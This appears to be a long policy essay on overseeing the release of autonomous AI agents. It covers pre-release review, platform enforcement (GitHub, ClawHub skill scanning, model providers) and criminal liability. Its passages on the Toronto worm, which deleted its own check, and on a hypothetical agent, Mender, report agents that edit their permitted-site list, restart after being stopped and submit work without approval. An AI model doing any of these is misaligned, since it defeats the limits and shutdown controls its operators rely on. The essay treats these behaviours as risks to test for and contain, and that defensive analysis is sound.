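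The argument is much stronger if it concerns who can change an agent's limits. An agent that writes code within limits it can't alter is still under somebody's control, however unpredictable the code, but one that can rewrite its limits, pay for its own servers and start copies that have their own money may not be. The essay on dri.es defends open publication of models and argues that governments should block a release only if it would make catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would reduce the danger. No known automaton comes near that threshold. But a developer can reasonably hold back a feature that no government should ban, particularly one that adds danger and is not very useful.

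Some developers will publish such agents anyway. Qu and colleagues expect people to do so for profit, or as open-ended experiments in the spirit of Bitcoin. Wen, however, could have achieved his stated aim with a much less autonomous agent. An automaton could pay for its own $5 server from a wallet that its creator can freeze, run on a host that knows whom to contact, and ask permission before starting a copy.

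## Review by peers before release

Sigil Wen chose Automaton's safeguards himself, and outsiders could criticise them only after the program's public release. In a review before release, outsiders examine an agent while its developer can still change it or keep it private, then advise the developer whether to publish it and in what form.

Peer review before release differs from the checks software already gets. Code reviewers ask whether a change works and fits the rest of the program. Security auditors look for flaws an attacker could use, as Trail of Bits did for OpenClaw ten months after its first release. Moderators decide how to handle what users have already posted. An agent can have clean code and no security flaws and still be unwise to publish, for example because it starts copies of itself that nobody can stop.

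### What a reviewer would check

A reviewer can learn something from the developer's description, but running the agent on an isolated machine gives more reliable answers.

| Question | A test the reviewer can run |
|---|---|
| What can the agent reach? | Give it a task that needs a blocked website or folder, and see whether it gets in |
| How does it stop? | Issue the stop command in the middle of a job, and look for scheduled tasks and copies an hour later |
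| What does it add to existing tools? | Give the same tasks and the same model to a harness that is already public |
| How did the developer contain it during testing? | Read the test logs, and check that the agent could not edit its own limits |

Comparing the new harness with an existing one directly measures uplift. If the public harness completes 6 of 20 tasks and the new one completes 7, the test shows no detectable improvement. If the new one completes 15, the difference is unlikely to be luck, and the reviewer should ask who would want the extra ability. The tasks have to match the danger, so a reviewer worried about break-ins needs practice machines to attack, not programming puzzles.

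The developer's test logs matter to reviewers because an agent that got around a limit in testing will probably do so again when operators run it. A reviewer of the Toronto worm, for example, would have wanted to see the log of the run in which it deleted its own check.

### Ethics boards and the Linux patches

Universities have the oldest version of this kind of review. In the United States, a researcher who plans to study people describes the study to an institutional review board, which first decides whether it counts as research on human subjects. If it does, the board examines the risks and how the researcher will obtain consent.

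These boards follow principles written for medicine and psychology. The Menlo Report of 2012 adapted them for research on computers and networks, where an experiment can affect people who never meet the researcher. The report asks researchers to respect people's right to decide whether to take part, to weigh harms against benefits, to distribute both fairly, and to respect the law and the public interest. The Department of Homeland Security, which published the report, has since archived it without replacing it, but security conferences still refer to it.

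A case at the University of Minnesota shows that formal review can miss harm to outsiders. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu wanted to show that someone could use small, seemingly helpful patches to slip vulnerabilities into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They sent the kernel's developers five patches from two anonymous Gmail addresses. According to a statement by IEEE S&P (2021), the security conference that accepted their paper, three of the patches contained bugs. The developers rejected all three, though not necessarily because they had noticed the bugs. Of the other two, one was a valid fix and one was unrelated to the study.

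Four reviewers put the paper in the top 5% of submissions. One briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed up on it, and the committee never discussed the paper at its online meeting because all four wanted to accept it. When Wu and Lu posted a summary on Twitter in November 2020, other security researchers objected. The conference's chairs then told the pair to consult their university's review board, although the experiment was over. The board ruled that the study was not human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper.

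Another project by the same group revived the dispute in April 2021, and this time the whole committee investigated. It found that the board had received too little detail about the experiment. It also found that the study broke the Menlo Report's guidelines, because the researchers had deceived developers without explaining themselves afterwards and had risked putting bugs into critical software. A test on a simulated project would have been at least as informative and much safer. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it.

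Most of the burden fell on the kernel's developers, who no longer trusted the university's earlier work and rechecked 435 contributions, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 developers whom the Linux Foundation's advisory board thanked for this. The University of Minnesota's computer science and engineering department apologised for the extra work and called the project "inappropriately designed" in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

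The university board ruled on a legal category, and the conference's reviewers mostly judged technical merit. Neither asked the people who would receive the patches. A panel made up only of agent developers could easily make the same mistake, so the panel should include someone who has to deal with what agents send, such as the maintainer of a busy open-source project.

### Security conferences

IEEE S&P responded by setting up an ethics committee and adding a checkbox to its forms so that authors or reviewers can refer a paper to it. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), studied such committees at the four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers. Typically, one or two committee members read a flagged paper, question its authors and make a recommendation, and the conference's chairs decide.

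Committees see a paper only after the research is finished. Three junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they would like advice earlier, but two senior ones recalled that a service offering early advice had closed, partly because few people used it. A paper also reaches the committee only if someone flags it, and a reviewer focused on the technical work may not do so. One interviewee suggested that committees also check a random sample of papers.

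The USENIX Security conference tried to make every author think about ethics. It required an ethics section from 2025, and rejected over 20% of papers in the first round under that rule, mainly because the section was missing. For the 2026 conference, USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2025) asked for up to a page on four subjects:

- everyone the research or its publication might affect
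- how it might affect them
- what the researchers did to reduce the harm
- why they decided to do the work and to publish it

Under the rules, a university board's approval was not enough, because such boards may not know computer security well. The rules also stated that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish. Authors normally had to share their code, but could withhold it if, for example, attackers might use it before defences were in place.

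Some authors treated the required ethics section as paperwork. Two junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they had copied wording from other papers or had a language model write it. In July 2026, USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) made the section optional for 2027 but still strongly encouraged it. Reviewers will still judge every paper's ethics, but USENIX expects familiar kinds of research to need little analysis and wants to save the effort for new or serious risks. A panel for agents should take the same approach, because most harnesses add too little to what is already public to justify a page about each.

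### Biosecurity and the power of funders

Biologists face a similar problem with dual-use research, such as experiments that could help doctors prepare for a dangerous virus or help someone make one. The United States replaced its 2024 rules for this work in July 2026. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that the White House science office approved the new policy on 20 July. The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly work that could make a pathogen more harmful. According to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in such rules, the policy also sets up a review for projects that might fall under the ban and gives duties to lead researchers, their institutions and funding agencies. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) adds that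 some projects will get an independent assessment at a higher level.

Earlier US rules on risky pathogen research relied mainly on lists. The law firm Butler Snow's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain of Function Research* describes the change as a move to a broader, risk-based test. A list is easy to apply but misses new dangers. A broader test can cover those, though it leaves researchers unsure whether it applies to their work. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the vague wording will cause confusion. For AI agents, a short list of features that call for review, such as self-replication, would probably work better as a first filter, with reviewers using their judgement after that.

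Biologists comply with these rules largely because their laboratories depend on grants, an incentive that a hobbyist paying $50 a month for a model doesn't have.

### Proposals for AI research

The Partnership on AI considered how AI researchers could get advice before publishing. It imagined a pool of experts, including security specialists, social scientists, people from affected communities and science-fiction writers. An organisation would pick a few suitable experts for each case and have them sign non-disclosure agreements. Researchers who followed their advice might earn a stamp of approval.

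It also warned of problems with review. Researchers will avoid a cumbersome process, so low-risk work needs a fast route. An elaborate review favours large organisations that can afford one, and reviewers may become gatekeepers. They may also lean towards secrecy, because nobody blames them for the benefits lost when work is withheld.

Guan and colleagues made their proposals after building the AI worm in Toronto. They found that their university had no suitable process for such work, so they had to design one. They recommend that independent experts review the containment of such experiments separately from the science, with minimum requirements for network isolation, monitoring and a kill switch. This separation makes sense because an experiment can produce brilliant results and still be unsafe.

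They also want common criteria for redaction. In their own paper, they weighed how much a detail would help someone build a worm against how much other researchers needed it to understand the threat. Finally, they want vetted researchers to have access to withheld code under agreed conditions. They plan to publish the test network and their containment methods so others can at least test defences in the same setting.

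Much of this depended on the university. Its officials advised on disclosure and could help protect the equipment from intruders, and it can keep vetting people who apply for the code after the researchers have moved to other jobs. A hobbyist has no legal office and can't vet applicants for years, but can still list who might be harmed by a release, apply the redaction test to a file, or ask a stranger to try to break the agent's limits.

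### Review for a developer working alone

The option that needs the fewest resources is a public checklist, which the developer fills in and stores beside the code. It could combine the four questions in the table with the four subjects USENIX asks about. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) points out that publication can do harm by giving attackers tools or methods. The Partnership on AI worries that a published list of possible harms might do the same. A developer could therefore publish the answers about access and stopping, and show the list of possible misuses only to reviewers.

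Developers who use a checklist are still assessing their own work. Two outside reviewers would help, ideally one who builds agents and one who has to deal with them. If each independently notices 60% of serious problems, together they will notice 84%. Friends who think alike will notice fewer. The developer should answer every concern in writing, even if only one reviewer raises it. In the Minnesota case, only one of the four reviewers raised the concern. But a single reviewer shouldn't have a veto, because projects with many vetoes tend to block good releases.

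Many developers don't know two people suited to review their agent. A volunteer panel could find reviewers for them. It could also offer a private notice period, in which the developer sends the agent to the panel and names a release date two weeks away. If nobody replies, the developer publishes on that date.

Such a panel would be small. Twenty volunteers giving four hours a month each could complete eight ten-hour reviews a month. CFG's *Beyond the binary* cites a count of nearly 150,000 public generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, so the panel would have to limit itself to agents that can change their own code or limits, start copies of themselves, control their own money or carry out attacks. After an agent's first release, the panel would need to review an update only if it changed which of these things the agent can do.

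An open-source foundation could run the panel, since it has staff and a bank account and is more likely to still exist in five years. It could also store confidential files and manage vetted access. However, a foundation shouldn't be the only judge of its own software. For example, a rival developer might reasonably want reviewers from outside the OpenClaw Foundation because of its ties to OpenAI.

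Platforms or funders could recognise a badge for agents that had passed review. When Hantke and colleagues suggested a badge for excellent ethical analysis, their interviewees gave it only 2.45 out of 5 on average, mostly because ethics seemed too subjective to certify. A badge for agents should therefore certify something narrow, such as that two named people tested this version on this date and the stop command worked. It must also expire, because an agent that edits its own code may no longer match the reviewed version the next day.

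### An imagined review

Suppose a programmer has built Mender, an agent that fixes bugs during the day and rewrites its own harness at night, keeping any change that improves its results. She wants to publish it under an open licence.

On day 1 she spends three hours on the checklist. Mender changes its own code, so she sends it to the panel and names day 15 as the release date. By day 3 the coordinator has found two reviewers with no stake in a competing project. One builds agents and the other maintains a popular code library.

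Each reviewer spends about four hours on tests during the next five days. Mender completes 13 of 20 programming tasks, compared with 11 for a public harness using the same model. Because of this small difference and Mender's lack of attack skills, the reviewers see little uplift. Its list of permitted websites is more worrying because Mender can edit the file that contains it, and in two of five trials it adds a blocked site to finish a task. The stop command ends the program, but a scheduled task starts it again ten minutes later. The maintainer also notices that Mender submits its fixes to other people's projects without asking its operator.

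The developer receives these findings on day 8. She moves the website list into a separate program that Mender can't alter, changes Mender so that stopping it also removes its scheduled task, and requires approval for submissions to other projects. On day 13 the reviewers repeat the failed tests, which takes each of them an hour. They recommend publication, and she releases Mender on schedule. The review has taken ten hours of the reviewers' time, a little of the coordinator's, and a few of the developer's evenings.

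Other findings would have led to other verdicts.

| Verdict | What might have led to it |
|---|---|
| Publish as it is | All the tests passed the first time |
| Publish after changes | The actual findings |
| Publish in stages | Mender's nightly edits sometimes broke the stop command, so self-editing should wait |
| Share only with vetted people | Mender was far better than public tools at breaking into practice machines |
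| Do not publish | Mender copied itself to other machines without permission, and the developer could not separate this from its useful functions |
| No agreement | The reviewers disagreed about the risk, so the developer receives both opinions and decides |

### Objections to a panel

The panel would have no authority, so the developer of Mender could have ignored it. But advice can still work, as it did when Connor Leahy kept his copy of GPT-2 private after one persuasive conversation. Conference ethics committees also only make recommendations. A developer who published against the panel's advice would at least know about the danger, and the panel could warn the companies most affected.

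Waiting two weeks for review is a long delay for a project that releases a new version every other day. It is much less of a burden if it happens only once, before the first release, when nobody is waiting for the software. An urgent security fix should never have to wait for the panel.

Capture by incumbents is harder to prevent. The people best qualified to review agents often work for AI companies or established projects, which might prefer fewer competitors. The coordinator can exclude direct rivals and require written reasons, and the fixed release date stops a reviewer from blocking a project by doing nothing, but reviewers could still exaggerate a risk. Publishing anonymised verdicts would let outsiders see whether newcomers did worse than well-known developers.

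Each additional reader increases the chance that the agent leaks. If each reviewer has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 20 reviewers and about 2% with two. The coordinator should send the code only to the people reviewing it. For an especially dangerous feature, reviewers may need only a written description at first.

The most serious objection is that those who most need review will skip it. TeamPCP would not have submitted Shai-Hulud to a panel. Careless developers may not realise that they have anything to submit. One interviewee told Hantke and colleagues of a similar problem in research, where the papers with the most ethical problems are those that "don't realize that ethics is applicable". The closed advice service also suggests that few people will volunteer. A panel would mainly help well-meaning developers who have misjudged a risk, such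 as Utku Sen. Before he published Hidden Tear, a reviewer could have asked him why a teaching example needed working ransomware. Other developers would need a platform, funder or law to give them a reason to apply.

### What open-source projects have adopted

Some open-source projects have rules that affect agents, but these mostly cover outside contributions. Matplotlib, for example, requires that a human understand any AI-written contribution. The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* welcome research on the kernel's public code but require researchers to get developers' explicit agreement before experimenting on them. That rule does not mention agents, but a similar one at matplotlib would have required MJ Rathbun's operator to get the maintainers' consent before starting the "social experiment".

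The OpenClaw project has gone further with its own software, which has a SECURITY.md file and has had an outside audit. Both came after the agent had become popular, and they deal more with flaws in the code than with whether to release a new ability.

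## What hosting platforms and model providers can enforce

A volunteer panel can advise developers but can't compel them. CARO's antivirus researchers could enforce their norm because a member who broke it would get no more samples. Developers of agents are mostly strangers to one another, some are anonymous, and they need nothing from a professional group. But they do need somewhere to post their code, and their operators usually need a model, a server and a way to pay. The companies that supply these, called intermediaries here, can close an account without knowing who is behind it, and there are far fewer of them than developers, so most enforcement among strangers falls to them.

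A release reaches hosting platforms and service providers in roughly this order: the site that hosts the code, the registry that distributes it as an installable package, the marketplace for add-ons, the model provider, and the companies that rent out servers and transfer money.

### GitHub and the ProxyLogon exploit

A Chinese hacking group was already exploiting four flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, when Microsoft patched them in early March 2021. The best known was called ProxyLogon. On 10 March the researcher Nguyen Jang posted a program on GitHub that combined two of the flaws to break into a server. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed it within hours.

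GitHub told Vice that it removed Jang's code after reports that it exploited a recently disclosed Microsoft Exchange flaw that attackers were using. By then, attackers had broken into at least 30,000 servers in the United States, according to Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github*. Jang didn't object to the removal. He said he had published the code to give administrators a last warning to patch, and that it needed changes before it would run. Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack a mole* (2021) says he put errors in the code on purpose, "just for trolling the reader". Three other researchers got it working with some adjustments, so the errors would have stopped only people with little skill.

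Other people in computer security were much angrier than Jang. Some alleged that GitHub had removed the code only because it targeted a Microsoft product, though SecurityWeek reported that GitHub had also removed exploits for other companies' software. Tenable's *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* argued that the removal took the code away from defenders while attackers went on sharing it in underground forums. Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021) pointed out that defenders could still find a copy on GitLab, a competing site. This weakens Tenable's complaint, but it also means the removal achieved less than GitHub might have hoped.

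Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who halted WannaCry in 2017, defended GitHub's removal of the exploit code. When a critic objected that Microsoft had already patched the Exchange flaws, Hutchins replied that more than 50,000 servers were still unpatched and called the release reckless, according to Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*. Hutchins had the stronger argument, because the patch was about a week old. HD Moore used to wait a month after the public advisory before adding his own exploits to Metasploit.

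GitHub then asked the public to help rewrite its policy. In *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*, Hanley (2021), GitHub's chief security officer, invited comments on a draft until 1 June. Hanley had posted the draft as a pull request, so anyone could object to specific wording.

GitHub's draft policy banned malware and exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". Jason Lang of the security firm TrustedSec told GitHub that this would make it the judge of what counts as harm, which one person might see in a single exploit and another in all of Metasploit. Robert Graham of Errata Security objected that attackers' programs automatically downloaded his code from GitHub, so he would technically break the rule without doing anything himself.

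In June GitHub adopted a revised version. According to its *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research*, the main changes were to explicitly permit dual-use security work, define what GitHub meant by harm, and add a right of appeal. Tenable called the revisions a good start but wanted GitHub to drop every provision for restricting dual-use content.

### The rule as it stands

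GitHub's *Active Malware or Exploits* policy allows users to post vulnerability research, malware and exploits, and GitHub assumes that they mean well. The policy prohibits using GitHub in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by delivering malicious programs or controlling hijacked machines. Technical harm means overconsumption of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or loss of data.

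GitHub makes an exception for rare cases of "very widespread abuse" of dual-use content. If attackers are using GitHub to distribute the code in an ongoing attack, GitHub may restrict access to that copy, usually by requiring a login. It removes the content only as a last resort, makes restrictions temporary where feasible, and tries to contact the owner. It also recommends, but does not require, that owners describe any harmful content in the README file and give a contact address in SECURITY.md.

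Under this wording, Jang's program might have stayed up. Attackers were exploiting the same flaws, but GitHub did not say they were downloading his code from its site to do so. If they had been, GitHub could not have used the milder remedy, because Jang had posted the code as a gist, a short standalone file that GitHub can't put behind a login.

GitHub's rule permits a developer to post an agent that can rent servers and start copies of itself if nobody has yet used it in an attack. The agent supports no unlawful attack, and automatically adding servers to handle a heavy workload is a plausible legitimate use. The rule would probably also permit a researcher to post a version that could break into the servers, as long as it was meant for study and no attack was under way. This is considerably more permissive than the norm for worms, under which the researcher would keep the code private.

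The rule also takes effect late for this kind of program. Suppose that a month later someone removes the agent's limits and its copies start breaking into machines. If each new copy downloads its code from the developer's repository, a login requirement would slow the spread. If each copy sends its own files to the next machine, GitHub's action would not affect the copies already running. GitHub's permission to post a replicating agent doesn't mean that anyone has checked whether posting it is wise.

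GitHub's two recommendations are more useful for such an agent than for an ordinary exploit. Developers can use the README to explain how to recognise and stop a copy, and a hosting company that finds one can use the contact address to ask about it.

### Why npm is different

GitHub also owns the package library npm, which its policy describes as a platform mainly "for installation and run-time use of code", not as a place for research.

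A visitor to a GitHub repository can read a worm's source code without running it. A programmer who installs an npm package also gets every package it depends on, often hundreds that the programmer never looks at, and some of these packages can run set-up scripts immediately. Files that serve as study material on GitHub can therefore become an attack when published on npm. For example, a programmer could install the Shai-Hulud clone "chalk-tempalte" just by mistyping "chalk-template".

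A developer with an experimental agent can use this distinction by publishing the source on GitHub but keeping it off npm until it has safe defaults. Anyone who wants to run it then has to fetch it deliberately. Someone else could still package it for npm, but they would be responsible for doing so.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

In early 2026, a publisher needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old to post a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for skills, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). This was risky because a skill runs with all of the agent's access to files and passwords.

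The security company Koi audited every skill on the site at the end of January. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 of the 2,857 skills were malicious and that 335 of those appeared to come from one campaign. They posed as cryptocurrency trackers or tools for summarising YouTube videos. Each had professional-looking instructions with a "Prerequisites" section that listed another program to install first. On Windows this program came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't look inside. On a Mac it stole saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

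Later totals vary widely. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a count of at least 1,184 by 5 February, all from twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Koi's count eleven days later was only 824. *Technical Report* (2026) gives 76, because its researchers included only cases they had confirmed by hand and did not have time to check everything their scanner flagged. In *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), a scan of an April snapshot flagged 2,473 suspicious skills, which the researchers ran in isolation and then reviewed by hand. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) published the marketplace's own verdicts, nearly all from an OpenAI model that weighed the results of several scanners.

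| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, start of February | 2,857 | 341 | A researcher checked every finding |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 | 824 | Koi's continued scanning |
| *Technical Report* | All in an archive of ClawHub | 76 | Manual review of some flagged skills |
| *From Instructions to Exploits*, 20 April | 66,157 | 627 | Scanner, test run and manual review |
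| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | ClawHub's automated verdict |

The share of malicious skills falls from 12% in the first row to 0.3% in the last, but the methods differ too much for the drop to be good evidence that ClawHub became safer. Even careful reviewers disagree about which skills are malicious. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 157 skills that an earlier study had confirmed as malicious and agreed with that label for only 95. Some of the others were risky but showed no sign that the author meant harm.

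### What scanning achieved

On 7 February (the date given in Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*), OpenClaw began scanning every skill with VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs. According to OpenClaw's announcement, ClawHub packs each skill into one file and computes a hash of it. If VirusTotal has no verdict for that hash, ClawHub uploads the whole file, and a language model reads the instructions and code to work out what the skill actually does. ClawHub approves skills judged benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily because a skill that was clean when published may later become malicious. OpenClaw admitted that this was "not a silver bullet", since a harmful instruction in ordinary English matches no virus signature.

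ClawHub later added other scanners, which seldom agree. Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia, found that 81.9% of flagged skills had been flagged by only one of three scanners. They suggest that VirusTotal mostly finds malware in attached files, whereas Nvidia's SkillSpector mostly finds instructions that give an agent too much power. If they are right, a marketplace needs both kinds of scanner.

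*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) provides the best test of ClawHub's scanners against human judgement. Two reviewers labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. Of the skills they thought deserved a flag, the scanner based on a language model had caught 61%, VirusTotal 25% and a set of fixed rules 22%. The reviewers would have flagged about a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These figures describe a pool of just 276 older skills. The reviewers flagged anything that needed a closer look, including carelessness, so the scanners may be much better at catching outright malware.

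Yang and colleagues tested detectors on malware specifically. The best one in use at any skill marketplace missed 4.9% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of benign ones. Most skills are benign, so false alarms can far outnumber correct flags. If 100 out of 10,000 skills are malicious, such a detector catches about 95 of them but also flags about 1,760 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twenty is right. On ClawHub itself, SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of skills, and users who see a warning that often will soon learn to ignore it.

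*From Instructions to Exploits* reports that by 15 July only 23 of the 627 malicious skills were still identifiable in ClawHub's public records. ClawHub had labelled 19 of these malicious and four suspicious. Two publishers had accounted for 88% of the 627, and all of their skills were gone. This suggests that closing a few accounts may have removed more malicious skills than judging skills one at a time, though the researchers don't credit any particular measure, and some of the skills may already have been withdrawn when they took their snapshot. Scanning did not keep every malicious skill out. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three marketplaces that already had security checks, including ClawHub.

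Users did little checking themselves. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment. Outsiders also became less able to check listings, because the public archive of skill files became inaccessible during the study and the site stopped showing the text of comments.

### Hugging Face after GPT-4chan

In June 2022, Hugging Face initially left Yannic Kilcher's model GPT-4chan up with warnings and disabled only the feature for trying it in a browser. Within days, it disabled downloads as well. The notice on the model's page said that using it to generate hate speech, spam or harassment on sites that prohibit bots was misuse.

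Hugging Face has since added an intermediate option. Authors can require people to log in and share their contact details before downloading a model, and can also make them wait for approval. A developer working alone can set up this simple form of vetted access in minutes. Its protection depends on how well the author vets people, who can give false names or pass the files on once approved. In 2023, Hugging Face rewrote its guidelines with consent as a core value. Under them, it also considers a model's origin, how its author handles it and how people use it.

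Automatic scanning would not have helped with GPT-4chan. OpenClaw notes that VirusTotal checks files on Hugging Face by comparing their hashes with those of known malware. This can find a virus hidden in a model file, but it can't detect whether the model writes abuse.

### What model providers can see and stop

A company that runs the model on its own servers has more power over a running agent than any code host does. The agent calls those servers at every step of its loop, so the provider can read a plan before the harness carries it out. The provider doesn't see what a tool does on the operator's machine until the harness sends back the result, and it sees nothing that the agent sends to a different provider.

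Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, applies to everyone who sends input to its models, including people who use them through a cloud company or another product. It therefore binds an OpenClaw operator who uses Claude, even if Steinberger doesn't know them. Anthropic monitors use and may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off anyone it suspects of a violation. The policy includes guidelines for agents as well as rules for all uses. Anthropic says in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that it has added controls for when its models take physical actions autonomously. It has also gathered its rules on deceptive campaigns into one section, which covers building tools for such a campaign as well as running one. A developer who used Claude to write an agent for managing fake accounts could therefore break the policy before anyone ran the agent. OpenAI and Google also forbid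 using their models to attack computers.

In 2026 Anthropic showed how quickly a provider can affect every user of a harness, although its reason had little to do with safety. Many people were running OpenClaw day and night on Claude subscriptions, which cost a flat monthly fee. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Anthropic changed a setting on its servers and several outside harnesses, including OpenClaw, suddenly stopped working. In mid-February it changed its terms to limit subscribers' logins to its own programs. From 4 April subscriptions no longer covered outside harnesses. Anthropic explained to customers, "These tools put an outsized strain on our systems". TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's side accused the company of locking out open source.

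Anthropic had not banned OpenClaw. Operators could still use Claude if they paid for each request, which costs a heavy user much more. In June the company announced a separate monthly allowance for agents but paused the plan two hours later. People using Claude through outside harnesses were still paying by usage in July, according to Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026).

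Model providers could use the same kind of control for safety. A provider could refuse requests from a harness known to start copies of itself without permission, or allow them only from operators who have identified themselves. A developer could disguise the harness's requests, but most operators would not go to that trouble. The provider would need to target the dangerous behaviour, because blocking all of OpenClaw to stop one agent like MJ Rathbun would also cut off many people who had done nothing wrong.

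None of this works on a model with public weights that runs on the operator's own computer, because no request reaches the model's publisher. The licence may forbid harmful uses, but the publisher would have to learn of a violation some other way. An operator can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

Operators who run open models themselves need suitable hardware, and the best open models are some months behind the strongest commercial ones. A provider's restrictions can therefore delay misuse that depends on the newest abilities, which gives defenders some time to prepare. The restrictions do much less to prevent misuse that last year's models could already support. Open models run on a rented service are an intermediate case, since the company running the model can monitor requests much as Anthropic does.

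### Servers and payments

A cloud company usually can't tell why a customer's program is doing something, but it can see unusual traffic, receive complaints and switch off the server. Switching off the server works whichever model the agent uses and however much of its own code it has changed, so it is the most dependable way to stop a single copy of an agent running on rented machines. To stop any copies descended from it, the company has to find the other servers paid for by the same customer or from the same wallet, and the agent may have spread the copies over several companies. A cloud company can't stop an agent running on a home computer, though the operator's internet provider could disconnect it.

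Payment companies can also restrict agents that spend money. A bank can cancel a card, and the issuer of a digital dollar such as USDC can freeze the coins in a particular wallet. EternalSeedBox pays for its servers in Bitcoin, which nobody can freeze in this way, but the marketplace that rents out the servers can still refuse it as a customer.

### The case against enforcement by intermediaries

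Intermediaries have their own commercial interests. Microsoft owned both the site that removed Jang's exploit and the software the exploit attacked. Anthropic sells Claude Code, which competes with the harnesses its subscriptions stopped covering, and the programmer behind the best-known of those harnesses had just joined OpenAI. Each company gave a plausible reason, and the evidence doesn't show that either acted in bad faith. But outsiders can't easily rule out bad faith, so a company loses some trust even when its restriction is justified.

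Broad rules also block legitimate work. In *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, Constantin (2026) reports developers' complaints that a blanket rule made no exemption for work that clients had commissioned. A company that handles millions of requests will often prefer a crude rule because it is easy to apply. Such rules are especially likely to block security testers, since testing a system looks much like attacking it. Yang and colleagues found the same mistake in skill scanners, which often flagged access to passwords without checking whether the skill needed it for its stated purpose.

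Removing code or a model from a platform often doesn't stop copies from circulating, as happened with Jang's exploit and GPT-4chan. Removal can still delay someone who doesn't know where to find a copy, and a few days may give owners of vulnerable systems time to install patches. That benefit is greatest in the first week or two and close to zero a year later, so GitHub has good reason to keep its restrictions temporary.

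The most troubling objection is that companies can cut off a developer on suspicion alone, without any legal process. In December 2010, Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, and PayPal, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling donations to it, after American politicians condemned the site, though no court had ruled against it. A developer who loses access to GitHub, a model provider and a payment company may be unable to continue a lawful project. GitHub's right of appeal is therefore one of the more valuable results of the ProxyLogon dispute. ClawHub offers only an email address for publishers who think a scanner made a mistake.

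Other intermediaries could easily adopt the better parts of GitHub's policy. They could tell the developer which rule was broken, try a warning or a login requirement before removal, and assign appeals to someone who didn't make the original decision. An attack in progress justifies acting first, as long as the explanation comes within days. If an agent has harmed no one, the company has time to ask the developer about it before acting.

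## Criminal liability and free speech

To convict a developer, a state must prove a particular act and, for nearly every offence in this area, a particular state of mind, whereas a company can close the developer's account on suspicion. The act may be running an agent against other people's computers, supplying it to someone who does, or publishing it. Courts are strictest about running an attack and most hesitant to punish publication, so someone can go to prison for launching a program whose author faces no penalty.

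### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's computer. Its operator acted with intent if she launched it to break in. She acted with knowledge if she only wanted a list of addresses but was practically certain the agent would break in to get it. She was reckless if she saw a serious risk of a break-in and went ahead without a good reason. She was negligent if she did not notice the risk but a careful person would have. Hacking laws seldom punish negligence, but it matters a great deal for compensation claims.

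The rules differ slightly between countries, but the state of mind that matters is always a person's. A log in which the model "decided" to guess a password therefore proves little about the operator. It becomes useful evidence if it shows what she told the agent to do, or that she read about the guess and let the agent continue.

### Running an agent against other people's computers

Robert Tappan Morris did not want his worm to crash any computers, and he argued on appeal that this should clear him. The Second Circuit rejected the argument in *United States v. Morris* (1991). The 1986 statute punished anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and thereby prevents others from using it, causing a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris said that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access. The judges compared the text with the 1984 version,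 in which Congress had put "knowingly" before both. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with the stricter "intentionally", but put it only before the access. Committee reports supported Morris by describing the offence as "malicious damage", but the judges gave more weight to the change in wording.

Morris also argued that he had permission to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, all on the same network, and had at most exceeded it. The court answered that he had used flaws in the network's mail and directory programs to get into machines where he had no account, rather than using the programs to send mail or look people up. The worm also guessed passwords. His sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Dealing with the worm cost each affected site between $200 and more than $53,000.

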